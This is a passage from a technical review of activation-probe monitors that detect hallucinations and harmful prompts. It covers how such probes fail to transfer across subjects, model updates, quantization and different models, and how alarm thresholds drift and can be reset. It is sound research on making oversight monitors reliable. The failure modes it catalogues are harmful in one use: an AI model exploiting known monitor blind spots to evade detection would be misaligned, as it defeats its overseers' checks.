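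This is the best evidence in the study that the kind of training data matters as well as the amount. It doesn't show that breadth of subject made the probe transfer to medicine and mathematics. Compared with the probes that failed between RAGTruth and SQuAD, this one read a larger model and was trained on far more labelled text, with labels for individual entities instead of whole answers. Any of these differences could have helped. To isolate breadth, someone could train one probe on legal prompts alone and another on an equally large mixture of subjects, then compare them on HealthBench.

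### Taking the question out of the answer

An answer's activations reflect what the question was about, and a probe can come to depend on that. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried to remove this information before training. Their method, question-answer orthogonal decomposition, takes two activation vectors from each layer: h_Q, from the last token of the question, and h_A, from the last token of the answer. It then subtracts the part of h_A that points in the same direction as h_Q:

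v = h_A − [(h_A · h_Q) / ‖h_Q‖²] h_Q

Suppose the vectors had only two entries, with h_Q = (2, 1) and h_A = (3, 4). Their dot product is 10 and the squared length of h_Q is 5, so the method subtracts 2 × (2, 1) from h_A and leaves v = (−1, 2). This vector is at right angles to h_Q, since (−1 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 0.

Yao and colleagues then choose which layers and entries to keep. They score each layer by the squared distance between the average v for correct answers and the average v for hallucinated ones, divided by the spread within the two groups. They select 15 layers, lowering the score of any layer whose average v points in nearly the same direction as that of one already chosen. Within each layer, they score the entries similarly and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score. A small neural network then classifies the answer from the remaining entries. The method uses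 activations from a single answer and added about 2% to generation time.

Yao and colleagues trained this probe on three general question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions) and tested it on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, without using any BioASQ labels. For comparison, they did the same with SAPLMA, which uses the answer's activations without modifying them. They also trained both detectors directly on BioASQ.

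| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, transferred | Orthogonal probe, trained on BioASQ | Orthogonal probe, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.757 | 0.592 | 0.746 | 0.722 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.792 | 0.568 | 0.775 | 0.756 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.553 | 0.784 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.832 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.775 |

The orthogonal probe is slightly worse than SAPLMA when both are trained on BioASQ, and much better when neither is. Its AUROC drops by only about 0.02 after transfer. A joint version that adds the question's activations back in is the best detector when trained on BioASQ, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.86, but falls to between 0.65 and 0.74 after transfer.

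These figures come from one random seed, on which SAPLMA scored unusually low for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Over five seeds with that model, SAPLMA averaged 0.724 and the orthogonal probe 0.768, which cuts the probe's lead from 0.14 to 0.04. The five include the seed in the table, so SAPLMA must have averaged about 0.75 on the other four, only 0.02 behind. With Qwen3-14B the probe's lead persisted, at 0.777 to 0.514. The orthogonal probe's scores also varied far less across seeds, with a standard deviation below 0.004 on both models, compared with nearly 0.05 for SAPLMA. This consistency matters even where the average gain is small, because an operator usually trains a detector once and can't tell whether the seed was a good one.

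The projection's contribution to the improvement is less clear. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, joining the question and answer activations without any projection gave 0.761 after transfer, 0.014 below the full method. On Qwen3-14B, the result without projection was 0.07 below the full method. The projection also removes only one direction per layer, and the answer's activations can encode the question in others. Yao and colleagues found that the projection reduced the activations' alignment with their source dataset by a little under half on both Qwen models.

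A probe reading only the question scored 0.711 on Qwen3-14B and 0.730 on Qwen3-30B-A3B after transfer. Without access to the answer, it can only recognise questions that the model tends to get wrong. The orthogonal probe scored 0.056 and 0.045 higher. Much of the signal that transfers to BioASQ may therefore be question difficulty, which can help a system decide when to search for documents but can't separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Using the orthogonal probe to rank several sampled answers to each question would show how much of its signal comes from the answer itself.

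BioASQ also resembles the training data in everything but subject. It is another question-answering dataset, and the same judge, DeepSeek-V3, labelled it and two of the three training sets. The experiment shows that a probe can still work after a change from general knowledge to biomedicine when the format and most of the labelling stay the same. Yao and colleagues leave open-ended writing and mathematical reasoning to future work.

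### Signals with a tested causal role

A probe can use anything that accompanies errors in its training data, including features the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, argue that features the model does use should be more reliable when the inputs change. They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks for which researchers at least partly understand how models reach an answer.

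In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A simple algorithm for this is to work out whether the name that isn't repeated came first or second, then copy that name. If the model uses this algorithm, some part of its activations should hold the value "first" or "second".

To find that part, Huang and colleagues run the model on two sentences, a base and a source, and combine their activations:

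r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The matrix Q picks out a small subspace. The formula replaces the base sentence's component in that subspace with the source sentence's and leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose the correct name came first in the base and second in the source. If the subspace encodes the name's position, the model should now complete the base sentence with its second name. Training adjusts Q until such swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts. This tests whether the subspace causally affects the output, which ordinary probe training does not.

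The same swap can predict whether an answer to an unfamiliar sentence is correct. Huang and colleagues copy the new sentence's position value into several sentences that the model is known to complete correctly. They score the answer by the share of those sentences in which the model then gives the name that the algorithm predicts. A low share suggests that the model didn't work out the position properly. This method, called *counterfactual simulation*, needs no examples of wrong answers, which is useful where errors are rare, but it requires running the model again for every swap.

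They then changed details that shouldn't affect the solution. They put the names in another language, replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign in a task about prices, added spelling mistakes, and reworded the prompts. Counterfactual simulation had the best AUROC in eight of the ten shifted tests. When the names changed language, it scored 0.997. The model's own confidence scored at most 0.767, and an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.607.

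That comparison changes the method along with the features. A fairer comparison is between two linear probes of the same kind, one trained on the last prompt token and the other on the activations that passed the causal test. Averaged over the ten shifted tests, the first scored 0.714 and the second 0.781. Nearly all of the gain came from six tests, and the probes scored about the same on the other four. Those four involved multiple-choice questions and an instruction-following task. The two probes also had identical scores on unshifted data for these tasks, probably because the causal signal is already at the last prompt token.

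The results for factual recall are the most relevant to hallucination. Both probes scored 0.895 on the original data, so an ordinary validation set would have given a developer no reason to prefer one to the other. The causal probe scored 0.910 after a change of language and 0.917 after a change in the prompt's worked examples, while the other probe scored 0.808 and 0.858.

A causal role isn't enough to make a feature useful, though. Huang and colleagues found some representations in early layers that strongly affect the output but predict errors poorly. They attribute this to the model computing these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

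Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether the direction that detects errors can also fix them. They trained probes on 500 trivia questions for each of seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations for hallucinated and correct answers, then added or subtracted it at three strengths in one layer just before the model began to answer. None of the 42 combinations of model, strength and sign corrected any wrong answers.

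Roy and colleagues give two possible explanations: the direction may only accompany errors without causing them, or the intervention may have been too crude. A third possibility is that the direction affects hallucination but still scores zero on this test. The intervention adds the same direction for every question, so it can't supply the name of a particular capital city. At best it might make the model more careful, and a model that switched from a wrong answer to "I don't know" would still count as uncorrected.

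Roy and colleagues report that the correction rate stayed at 0% when they sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token. This is also odd, because their best model answers more than 60% of these questions correctly, so a second random attempt should occasionally succeed even if the steering does nothing. The steering may have damaged the output, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about what the direction represents.

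Neither study settles whether causal testing would make a hallucination monitor transfer better. Huang and colleagues show that it helps when the task stays the same but its surface changes. They did not move a probe from trivia to law, and most of what an assistant writes has no known algorithm to test against. Roy and colleagues tested correction but not transfer, so their result doesn't show that a probe that fails to correct errors will also fail on new data. A direct test would take several probes that score equally well on their own dataset, measure how strongly each one's features affect the answer, and check whether probes whose features have stronger effects do better on a new subject.

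### A few labels from the new setting

The last remedy is to use some data from the monitor's new setting, but as little as possible. The most hopeful example involves a different kind of monitor. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), by McKenzie and colleagues, uses synthetic conversations to train probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to recognise interactions that could lead to significant harm. According to the abstract, the probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data not used in training.

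According to second-hand figures, the mean is 0.94 after the probes train on 32 labelled examples from the new data, and above 0.97 after 256. These figures deserve less weight than the others here, but if they are accurate, the rise from 0.91 to 0.97 would remove two-thirds of the ranking errors.

Hallucination monitors are unlikely to improve as much with so few labels. The high-stakes probe already ranked the new data well, so the extra labels only had to refine it, but a hallucination probe that has dropped to chance has little to refine. When Lee and colleagues adapted such probes with 500 labels, the average AUROC reached only 0.703. A probe that already performed as well as Obeso and colleagues' did on HealthBench would be a much better starting point, so combining broad training with a few local labels may work best. Obeso and colleagues' smaller experiments also give an idea of how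 many labels it takes to train a new probe. With 2,000 labelled long answers for each of three other models, linear probes reached AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.85 on LongFact.

Hallucination labels also take more work to produce. An annotator can mostly tell whether a conversation is high-stakes by reading it, but checking whether an answer is true requires looking things up, and the answer may contain dozens of names, dates and citations. Obeso and colleagues note that methods which check every claim can turn one sentence into tens of claims, each needing several searches. They limited their own human check to 50 entities because manual verification takes so long. In medicine or law, the annotator may also have to be a specialist.

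When hallucinations are rare, a team has to label even more answers. At a hallucination rate of 3%, a random sample of 32 answers contains one hallucination on average and has a 38% chance of containing none. A sample of 256 would contain about eight, and collecting 32 hallucinated answers would require checking more than 1,000. Labeling mistakes also matter more in small samples. If 16% of labels are wrong, as the disagreement rate in Obeso and colleagues' human check might suggest, a set of 32 has about five wrong labels, which could easily outnumber the real hallucinations.

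A team can find errors faster by checking the answers that its current monitor scores highest, but these are errors the monitor already catches. After a shift, the errors it misses are the most useful for retraining it. The team therefore also has to check some answers that the monitor passed, even though most of them will be correct.

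## Tests after the monitored model itself changes

In most of the experiments so far, the data changed while the monitored model stayed the same. In deployment, developers also fine-tune the model, replace it with a new version, or store its weights at lower precision. Any of these changes can break a probe, because it was trained on the original model's activation vectors.

Suppose a model represents a wrong answer as (1, 0) and the probe's weights are also (1, 0), so the answer scores 1. Another model could represent the same answer rotated by 90 degrees, as (0, 1), with its later layers adjusted to match. It would write the same text, but the old probe would score the answer 0.

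There is no reason to expect separately trained models to share activation coordinates, and their activation vectors often have different numbers of dimensions. A fine-tuned model starts from its predecessor's weights, so it keeps most of the predecessor's coordinates. Whether a probe trained on the predecessor still works depends on how much fine-tuning changes them.

### Updates to the same model

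Few studies run an unchanged probe on successive versions of one model. The two most direct ones test monitors for harmful requests and similar properties, and there seems to be no comparable test of a hallucination monitor.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and dangerous requests among harmless ones with similar wording. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and applied the old probes to the new activations. *Quantization*, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, lowered AUROC only slightly, by a median of 0.002 to 0.006 depending on the method, and no probe ended below 0.70.

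Fine-tuning lowered AUROC much more. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, lowered it by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and left it below 0.70 in 14%. QLoRA, which does the same to a quantized model, lowered it by at least 0.05 in 54% of cases.

A case is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample, and all six tested layers count equally. A developer would deploy a probe on a well-chosen layer, so these percentages aren't the odds that a deployed monitor fails. They also combine monitors with very different results. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, but in only 8% for dangerous requests with harmless lookalikes. For high-stakes situations, the median loss of AUROC was 0.014, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points, a drop that an operator who rechecked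 only AUROC could easily miss.

The updated activations usually still contained the information the probes needed, since new probes trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired old probes without labels, by running both versions of the model on the same prompts and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a smaller set of tests, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion was lenient, since regaining half of the lost AUROC was enough, but the personal-information probes returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. This repair requires the operator to keep the old model, or at least its activations on a set of prompts.

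Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, got a more encouraging result. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them to the developer's chat version of each model and to a version fine-tuned on reasoning text from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, the dataset that supplied the training prompts, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

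The geometry from the dataset-transfer experiments explains why this rotation did so little harm. If only the angle matters, a 30-degree rotation keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the classes, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90. A rotation of 83 degrees, the angle Lee and colleagues found between datasets, would keep only 12%.

The false alarm rate was less stable. Tsatsos also tested the probes on benign prompts that sound harmful, taken from another dataset. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text. AUROC on that dataset changed by at most 0.042. Because the prompts and the threshold were the same, the model update alone was enough to cause a threshold failure.

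The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan's most stable monitor, which lost a median of only 0.005 AUROC, also used XSTest.

Hallucination monitors could well be more fragile than prompt monitors, partly because many of them are applied to the model's answer. In a small check by Duan, probes on the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, while probes on the prompt lost 0.030. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern for probes moved between base models and their post-trained versions. The probes worked on the tokens of a passage, but transferred only partially at the position where the model forms its answer. For Gemma 3 4B on newspaper text, almost nothing transferred at that position.

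Updating the model also changes the labels needed to test a hallucination monitor. The updated model writes new answers, with some old errors gone and some new ones added, so a proper test would have to collect and label those answers. Duan and Tsatsos could reuse the same prompts and labels because a harmful request is still harmful when the model changes.

It is also unclear how much numeric precision matters. Rathmayr and colleagues saw larger losses after their accidental mismatch than Duan found with quantization. This might be because the accident wasn't a controlled comparison, or because their probe averages activations over a whole response while Duan's reads one prompt token. An operator can easily check the effect of precision by running the same labelled answers through the model at both precisions.

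### Three experiments that are easy to confuse

Some studies report that hallucination detectors fail on other models, and others report that they transfer well. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study reused.

The most demanding test applies one model's probe to another model's activations. In a pilot for a new detection method, *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on one model's hidden states and ran it on another's. Across five pairs of models, AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance level. The paper also compared each answer's ten nearest neighbours in the two models' activation spaces, and only 3% to 11% matched. That is far above the 0.2% expected by chance, but it leaves little shared structure for a fixed classifier to use.

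Testing a probe on a model of a different width requires converting the vectors to the same length, and a poor conversion could itself cause the probe to fail. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoided this problem by using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth. Ordinary probes trained on one model still scored at chance on the other.

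In an *observer* experiment, model B writes an answer, model A reads it, and a probe trained on model A scores model A's activations. The probe still reads the model it was trained on, and only the source of the text changes. Obeso and colleagues trained probes with adapters on five models and used each probe to check the other four models' answers. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's score on its own model's answers. This method requires an extra pass through the observer for every answer.

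Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect general signs of factual error, not signals specific to the model that wrote the text. If so, a monitor gains little from access to that model's uncertainty. But their adapters modify the reading model, which may have made it better at checking facts, so the result may not extend to plain linear probes. Answers from larger models were also harder to check. A smaller observer may lack the relevant facts, which would become a bigger problem as the monitored model improves.

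Rathmayr and colleagues designed their monitor as an observer from the start. The observer reads the retrieved documents, the question and the answer. They average its middle-layer activations, reduce them to 512 numbers, and fit a probe to the result. With four observers, this method reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer contained unsupported claims gave only 0.418 to 0.728, though with a single untuned prompt.

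To test the probe on answers from unfamiliar models, researchers retrained it without the answers from one of RAGTruth's six models at a time. RAGTruth gives every source text to all six, so leaving out a model's answers still leaves its prompts in the training data. When the researchers also removed those prompts, average AUROC fell by 0.003. They estimated that an unseen model would probably lower AUROC by no more than about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how the probe would perform on a much newer model.

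The probes' performance fell more on new tasks than on text written by new models. On HaluEval, the RAGTruth probes scored 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries and 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue. They scored 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu had already shown that many of HaluEval's hallucinated answers can be identified by their wording.

In the remaining experiment, Obeso and colleagues reused only the labelled text. They ran Mistral-Small-24B over answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written and trained a new probe on Mistral's activations. The AUROCs of this probe and one trained on Mistral's own answers differed by no more than 0.02. After a model change, a team may therefore be able to keep its expensive labels even if it has to discard the probe.

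| What the experiment reuses | Model whose activations train the probe | Model whose activations it scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights on another model (Deng and colleagues) | A | B | AUROC 0.47–0.52 |
| Probe and its model, on another model's text (Obeso and colleagues) | A | A | Typically within 0.02–0.04 of the same-model score |
| Labelled text, with a new probe (Obeso and colleagues) | B | B | Within 0.02 of training on B's own text |

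These results are compatible, because only the experiment in the top row tests a probe in coordinates it wasn't trained on. The observer design protects a monitor from updates to the model that writes the answers, but not from updates to the observer. Rathmayr and colleagues haven't tested whether a probe trained on one observer works on another, and they expect it won't.

### Giving different models shared coordinates

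Some researchers try to convert activations into a form that several models share. Deng and colleagues replaced raw hidden states with features that weight tokens by their distances from one another, which raised cross-model AUROC to 0.62–0.67. Perplexity, which is computed from token probabilities and needs no training, scored about 0.63, and semantic entropy about 0.75. Their full method learns the relations between tokens instead of fixing them by hand.

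*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) trains one detector, ACT-ViT, on several models, with a separate linear adapter to convert each model's activations. Applying the detector to an unseen model requires training only a new adapter, but this needs labelled answers from that model. The adapted detector beat ordinary probes and probability scores in 13 of 15 tests, usually by a few hundredths of AUROC.

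Bakker and Louizos need no labels from the new model. They describe each example by its similarity to a fixed set of *anchor* examples, a method called relative representations. For trivia and mathematics, they choose 300 anchors from the training data and run every model on them. They join each model's activations from all layers into one long vector, written g(a₁) for the first anchor, g(a₂) for the second, and so on. For a new example x, they calculate its angle to each anchor:

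rᵢ(x) = arccos[ g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ]

The probe then takes the 300 angles as input instead of the activations. In the earlier two-number example, the anchor at (1, 1) is 45 degrees from the answer at (1, 0). The quarter turn moves the anchor to (−1, 1) and the answer to (0, 1), which are still 45 degrees apart. Every model produces 300 angles in the same order, whatever its width or depth, so a probe trained on one model can run unchanged on another.

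Real models aren't exact rotations of each other, so the method may still fail. Bakker and Louizos tested it by predicting whether the final answer to a MATH problem would be correct, using the first 128 tokens of the solution. Anchored probes averaged 0.818 on the model they were built for and 0.752 on other models. Choosing the source probe that did best on the other labelled models raised the transferred score to 0.780, about the same as an ordinary probe trained on the target model (0.779).

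They then changed the data as well, moving probes from MATH to GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems:

| Probe trained on MATH, tested on GSM8K | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, same model | 0.630 |
| Anchored probe, same model | 0.753 |
| Anchored probe, different model | 0.705 |

The anchored probe from another model outperforms the target model's own ordinary probe. Changing the model still lowers performance by 0.048, so the advantage comes from how well anchored probes handle the new data. Some of that advantage may be due to the extra layers, because the ordinary probe uses only one. Both datasets contain mathematics problems, so this shift is much milder than one from trivia to law.

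Anchored probes also held up better than ordinary ones when Bakker and Louizos repeated a version of Duan's update test on two Qwen2.5 models, though that test again monitored safety, not hallucination. Their multiple-choice results look stronger, with transferred AUROCs of about 0.96 on the two-option version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. But those probes predict which option is correct, not whether the model's own answer is wrong.

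Some probes failed completely when transferred to a different model. On TruthfulQA, probes from every other model scored near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model did well. On MATH, transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785. Trivia probes had transferred to GPT-OSS successfully, so success on one task did not guarantee success on another. Without labelled answers from GPT-OSS, an operator could not have calculated AUROC to detect the failure.

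## Measurements of alarm thresholds on new traffic, and ways to reset them

An alarm threshold can fail even when the monitor's AUROC is unchanged. If a shift adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same, but more correct outputs score above the old threshold.

The clearest measurements of this drift come from probes that detect harmful prompts and rule violations. There is less evidence about hallucination detectors, and most of it concerns output-based uncertainty.

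### False alarms at an unchanged threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran an experiment like Duan's but measured the false-positive rate as well as AUROC. They set the thresholds of harmful-prompt probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the monitored model with an updated public version. In the worst of the 18 main tests, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. It at least doubled in ten tests and fell by half or more in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so all 18 probes would have passed Duan's criteria, which use AUROC.

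Shire and Kim also tried Duan's label-free repair, which maps the new model's activations back to the old model's. It preserved AUROC but often left the threshold wrong. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one type of map, and in 13 with another. A team that repairs a probe this way still has to recheck the threshold.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors of harmful prompts on four chat models. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds, with the models unchanged, to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain real users' messages. The table shows the results for a linear probe and for MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with reference prompts at several layers.

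| False-positive rate (target 5%) | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK on ToxicChat | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe on ToxicChat | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Linear probe on WildChat | 23.2% | 17.4% | 25.6% | 15.2% |

Each threshold came from only 200 prompts, so some error was likely, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

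One likely cause is that both detectors had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Dolly prompts therefore got unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for other prompts. A hallucination monitor could easily have the same problem if its builders train it on one benchmark and set the threshold on held-out answers from that benchmark.

A threshold can also become unreliable when the subject changes. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied an activation probe that detects breaches of written rules in areas such as healthcare and finance. They report that using one threshold for all domains, with a target of 95% recall, gave false-positive rates of 77% to 94%. A recall target this high makes false alarms common even without a shift, so these figures can't be compared directly with those in the table. Their solution is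 to reuse the probe's direction in a new domain but set a new threshold there.

### Thresholds for hallucination detectors

In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) chose the thresholds that gave six hallucination detectors their best F1 scores in one domain, then applied them to the other domains. Most of the detectors use output-based signals, such as disagreement among sampled answers. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each answered 50 questions per domain. They hallucinated on 2.5% of commonsense questions, 74% of open-domain questions and 93% of scientific ones.

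The last row of the table is calculated for comparison. A rule that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the hallucination rate r, so its F1 is 2r/(1 + r).

| Threshold chosen on | F1 on commonsense | F1 on open-domain | F1 on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| No threshold: flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

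Cherif concludes that the hallucination rates explain most of this pattern, and the last row supports that. Flagging every answer would have done better than moving thresholds between open-domain and scientific questions, even though those thresholds seem to transfer well. The low scores on commonsense questions are equally hard to interpret, because only 5 of the 200 answers were wrong. With so few errors, any threshold that raises many alarms will get a low F1, however well the detector ranks the answers. The experiment shows that you can't tell from F1 whether the hallucination rate or the detector changed.

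*Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of correct answers that pass, which doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. Across 96 transfers between question-answering datasets, the paper's own token-probability score averaged 69.3% and semantic entropy averaged 64.5%, while guessing would give 50%. Averages for particular pairs of datasets ranged from 62.4% to 75.1%. The old thresholds were still better than guessing, but too inaccurate for a gate that withholds answers. Both scores come from output probabilities, so a probe's thresholds could drift more or less.

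### Flagging a fixed share of recent answers

Operators can reset a threshold in several ways, which need different data from the new setting.

| Reset | Data needed | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the highest-scoring share of answers | Recent answers, without labels | The number of alarms |
| Refit the link between scores and probabilities | Recent answers, with labels | The probability that each score stands for |
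| Rescale the scores within each subject | Recent answers sorted by subject, without labels | A common scale for all subjects |
| Correct for a new hallucination rate | The old and new rates, and calibrated scores | The probability that each score stands for, if each class looks the same as before |

The easiest way to reset a threshold is to set it at a quantile of recent scores. To flag 10% of answers, the operator uses the 90th percentile. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) sets a gate this way in a system that stops a language model from reciting its training data. As the paper describes it, the quantile fixes the nominal share of positions at which the probe fires, but not how many of those interventions are mistakes.

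For rare misuse, the share of traffic flagged is almost the same as the false-positive rate, because nearly all of the traffic is harmless. Hallucinations are often far more common. If r is the hallucination rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, the share flagged is:

q = rR + (1 − r)F

Fixing q leaves R and F free to vary. The table shows their possible values when an operator flags 10% of the traffic.

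| Share of traffic that is bad | Possible false-positive rates | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (rare misuse) | 9.9% to 10.0% | 100% |
| 3% | 7.2% to 10.3% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% to 14.3% | 33% |

If 30% of answers are wrong and the monitor flags only 10% of all answers, even a perfect detector misses two-thirds of the errors. The monitor from the earlier example, with 70% recall at a 10% false-positive rate, would do slightly worse. If its scores for correct and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, flagging 10% of answers would give it a recall of about 31% and a false-positive rate of about 1%. An operator who had assumed that flagging 10% of answers meant a 10% false-positive rate would get less than half the intended recall. Reaching 70% recall would require flagging 28% of answers.

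Setting the threshold at a quantile also hides changes in the hallucination rate. If the rate fell from 30% to 3%, the monitor would still flag 10% of answers, but precision would drop from about 93% to 20%. Flagging a fixed share makes sense when human reviewers can check only a limited number of answers. It is a poor rule for a gate that withholds answers, because the gate would keep withholding 10% of them even if the model almost stopped hallucinating.

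Setting the quantile on correct outputs alone controls the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim did the equivalent for their probes, without any new labels, by rescoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model. In the nine tests for which they report this reset, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

Resetting a threshold doesn't improve the detector, though. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset their linear probe's threshold on harmless ToxicChat prompts, its false-positive rate fell to about 3–5%, but its average detection rate for harmful prompts also fell, from 77–95% to 40–71%, depending on the model. The original threshold had achieved the higher detection rate only by raising several times as many false alarms as planned.

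This method is harder to use for hallucinations. A stored harmless prompt stays harmless after a model update, but the updated model writes new answers, and someone has to check which are correct. The operator could reuse old, verified answers, but the monitor would then run on text that the new model didn't write. Lee and colleagues found that a probe direction can fail completely when the source of the answers changes.

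### Recalibrating with labelled answers

With labelled answers from the new setting, a team can work out what each score now means. *Platt scaling* fits a curve with two parameters:

p = σ(as + b)

Here s is the monitor's raw score, p is the estimated probability that the answer is hallucinated, and σ is the sigmoid function that the linear probe also uses. Fitting adjusts a and b to match the labels. Because the method estimates only two numbers, it can work with a small sample, but it assumes that the true relation between score and probability has this shape.

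*Isotonic regression* drops that assumption and fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It sorts the answers by score and merges neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose five answers, from the lowest score to the highest, have the labels correct, hallucinated, correct, hallucinated, hallucinated. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both a hallucination probability of 0.5. The fitted probabilities are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Pesaranghader and Li recommend isotonic regression for severe errors that don't follow a simple curve. Its weakness is that a few labels can produce complete certainty, as with the zeros and ones in this example.

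Once the scores are accurate probabilities, the operator can choose a threshold by comparing the harm done by each kind of mistake. If withholding a correct answer does three times as much harm as releasing a wrong one, the gate should withhold an answer only when its probability of being wrong is above 75%. A formal guarantee on the error rate needs further assumptions.

The labels have to come from the new setting, because the same score can correspond to a different probability there. Even a few labels can help a detector that already ranks examples well. Sadhu and colleagues also reset the thresholds of separate safety models, which read text instead of the monitored model's activations, with a budget of ten labelled pairs. F1 for Qwen3Guard rose from 0.158 to 0.804. Its AUROC was 0.908, so its low F1 had come mostly from a badly placed threshold. Llama Guard 3, which had an AUROC of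 0.749, improved less, with F1 rising from 0.265 to 0.580.

Recalibration can't repair a ranking failure if it applies the same increasing function to every answer's score. If a correct answer scores 0.8 and a hallucinated one scores 0.6, no such function can rank the hallucinated answer higher. Isotonic regression can give them equal scores but can't reverse their order. Platt scaling can reverse the whole ranking if the fitted coefficient a is negative. That would fix a detector that tends to score correct answers above hallucinated ones, such as the code classifier tested on moral judgements, but not one whose ranking is random.

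The transferred probe direction that Lee and colleagues tested ranked model-generated answers no better than chance. A well-fitted recalibration would give each of those answers a probability close to the overall hallucination rate. The *calibration error*, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, would then be near zero, so this measure alone wouldn't show that the monitor is useless for choosing which answers to withhold.

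Recalibrating token scores before combining them can help, because it changes their totals. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes a detector that accumulates evidence token by token to find where a hallucination begins. Dividing every score by the same constant left the information per token unchanged. Isotonic regression increased it by only 12%, and the paper concludes that better features would help more than further tuning.

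### Putting different subjects on one scale

A monitor may rank answers well within each subject but badly across subjects, because its typical score differs between them. Adjusting the scores separately for each subject can then improve the overall ranking. The usual method is to subtract the subject's average score and divide by its standard deviation:

z = (s − m) / d

Here m and d are the mean and standard deviation of recent scores in the same subject. This needs no hallucination labels, but the system has to identify each answer's subject and have enough recent answers to estimate m and d.

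The adjustment also removes real differences in risk. In the RAGTruth test set that Dubanowska and colleagues used, Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 82% of business descriptions and 34% of summaries. After normalisation, both tasks would have the same average score, so a single threshold would tend to flag similar shares of each. It would then flag too few business descriptions and too many summaries.

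In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) show that differences between subjects can badly distort a score. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prepared answers about multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. One of their measures, the *hidden score*, describes how widely an answer's activations are spread. For large numerical errors, its AUROC was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on history, 0.53 on counting, and 0.57 on all three together. The scores differed far more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

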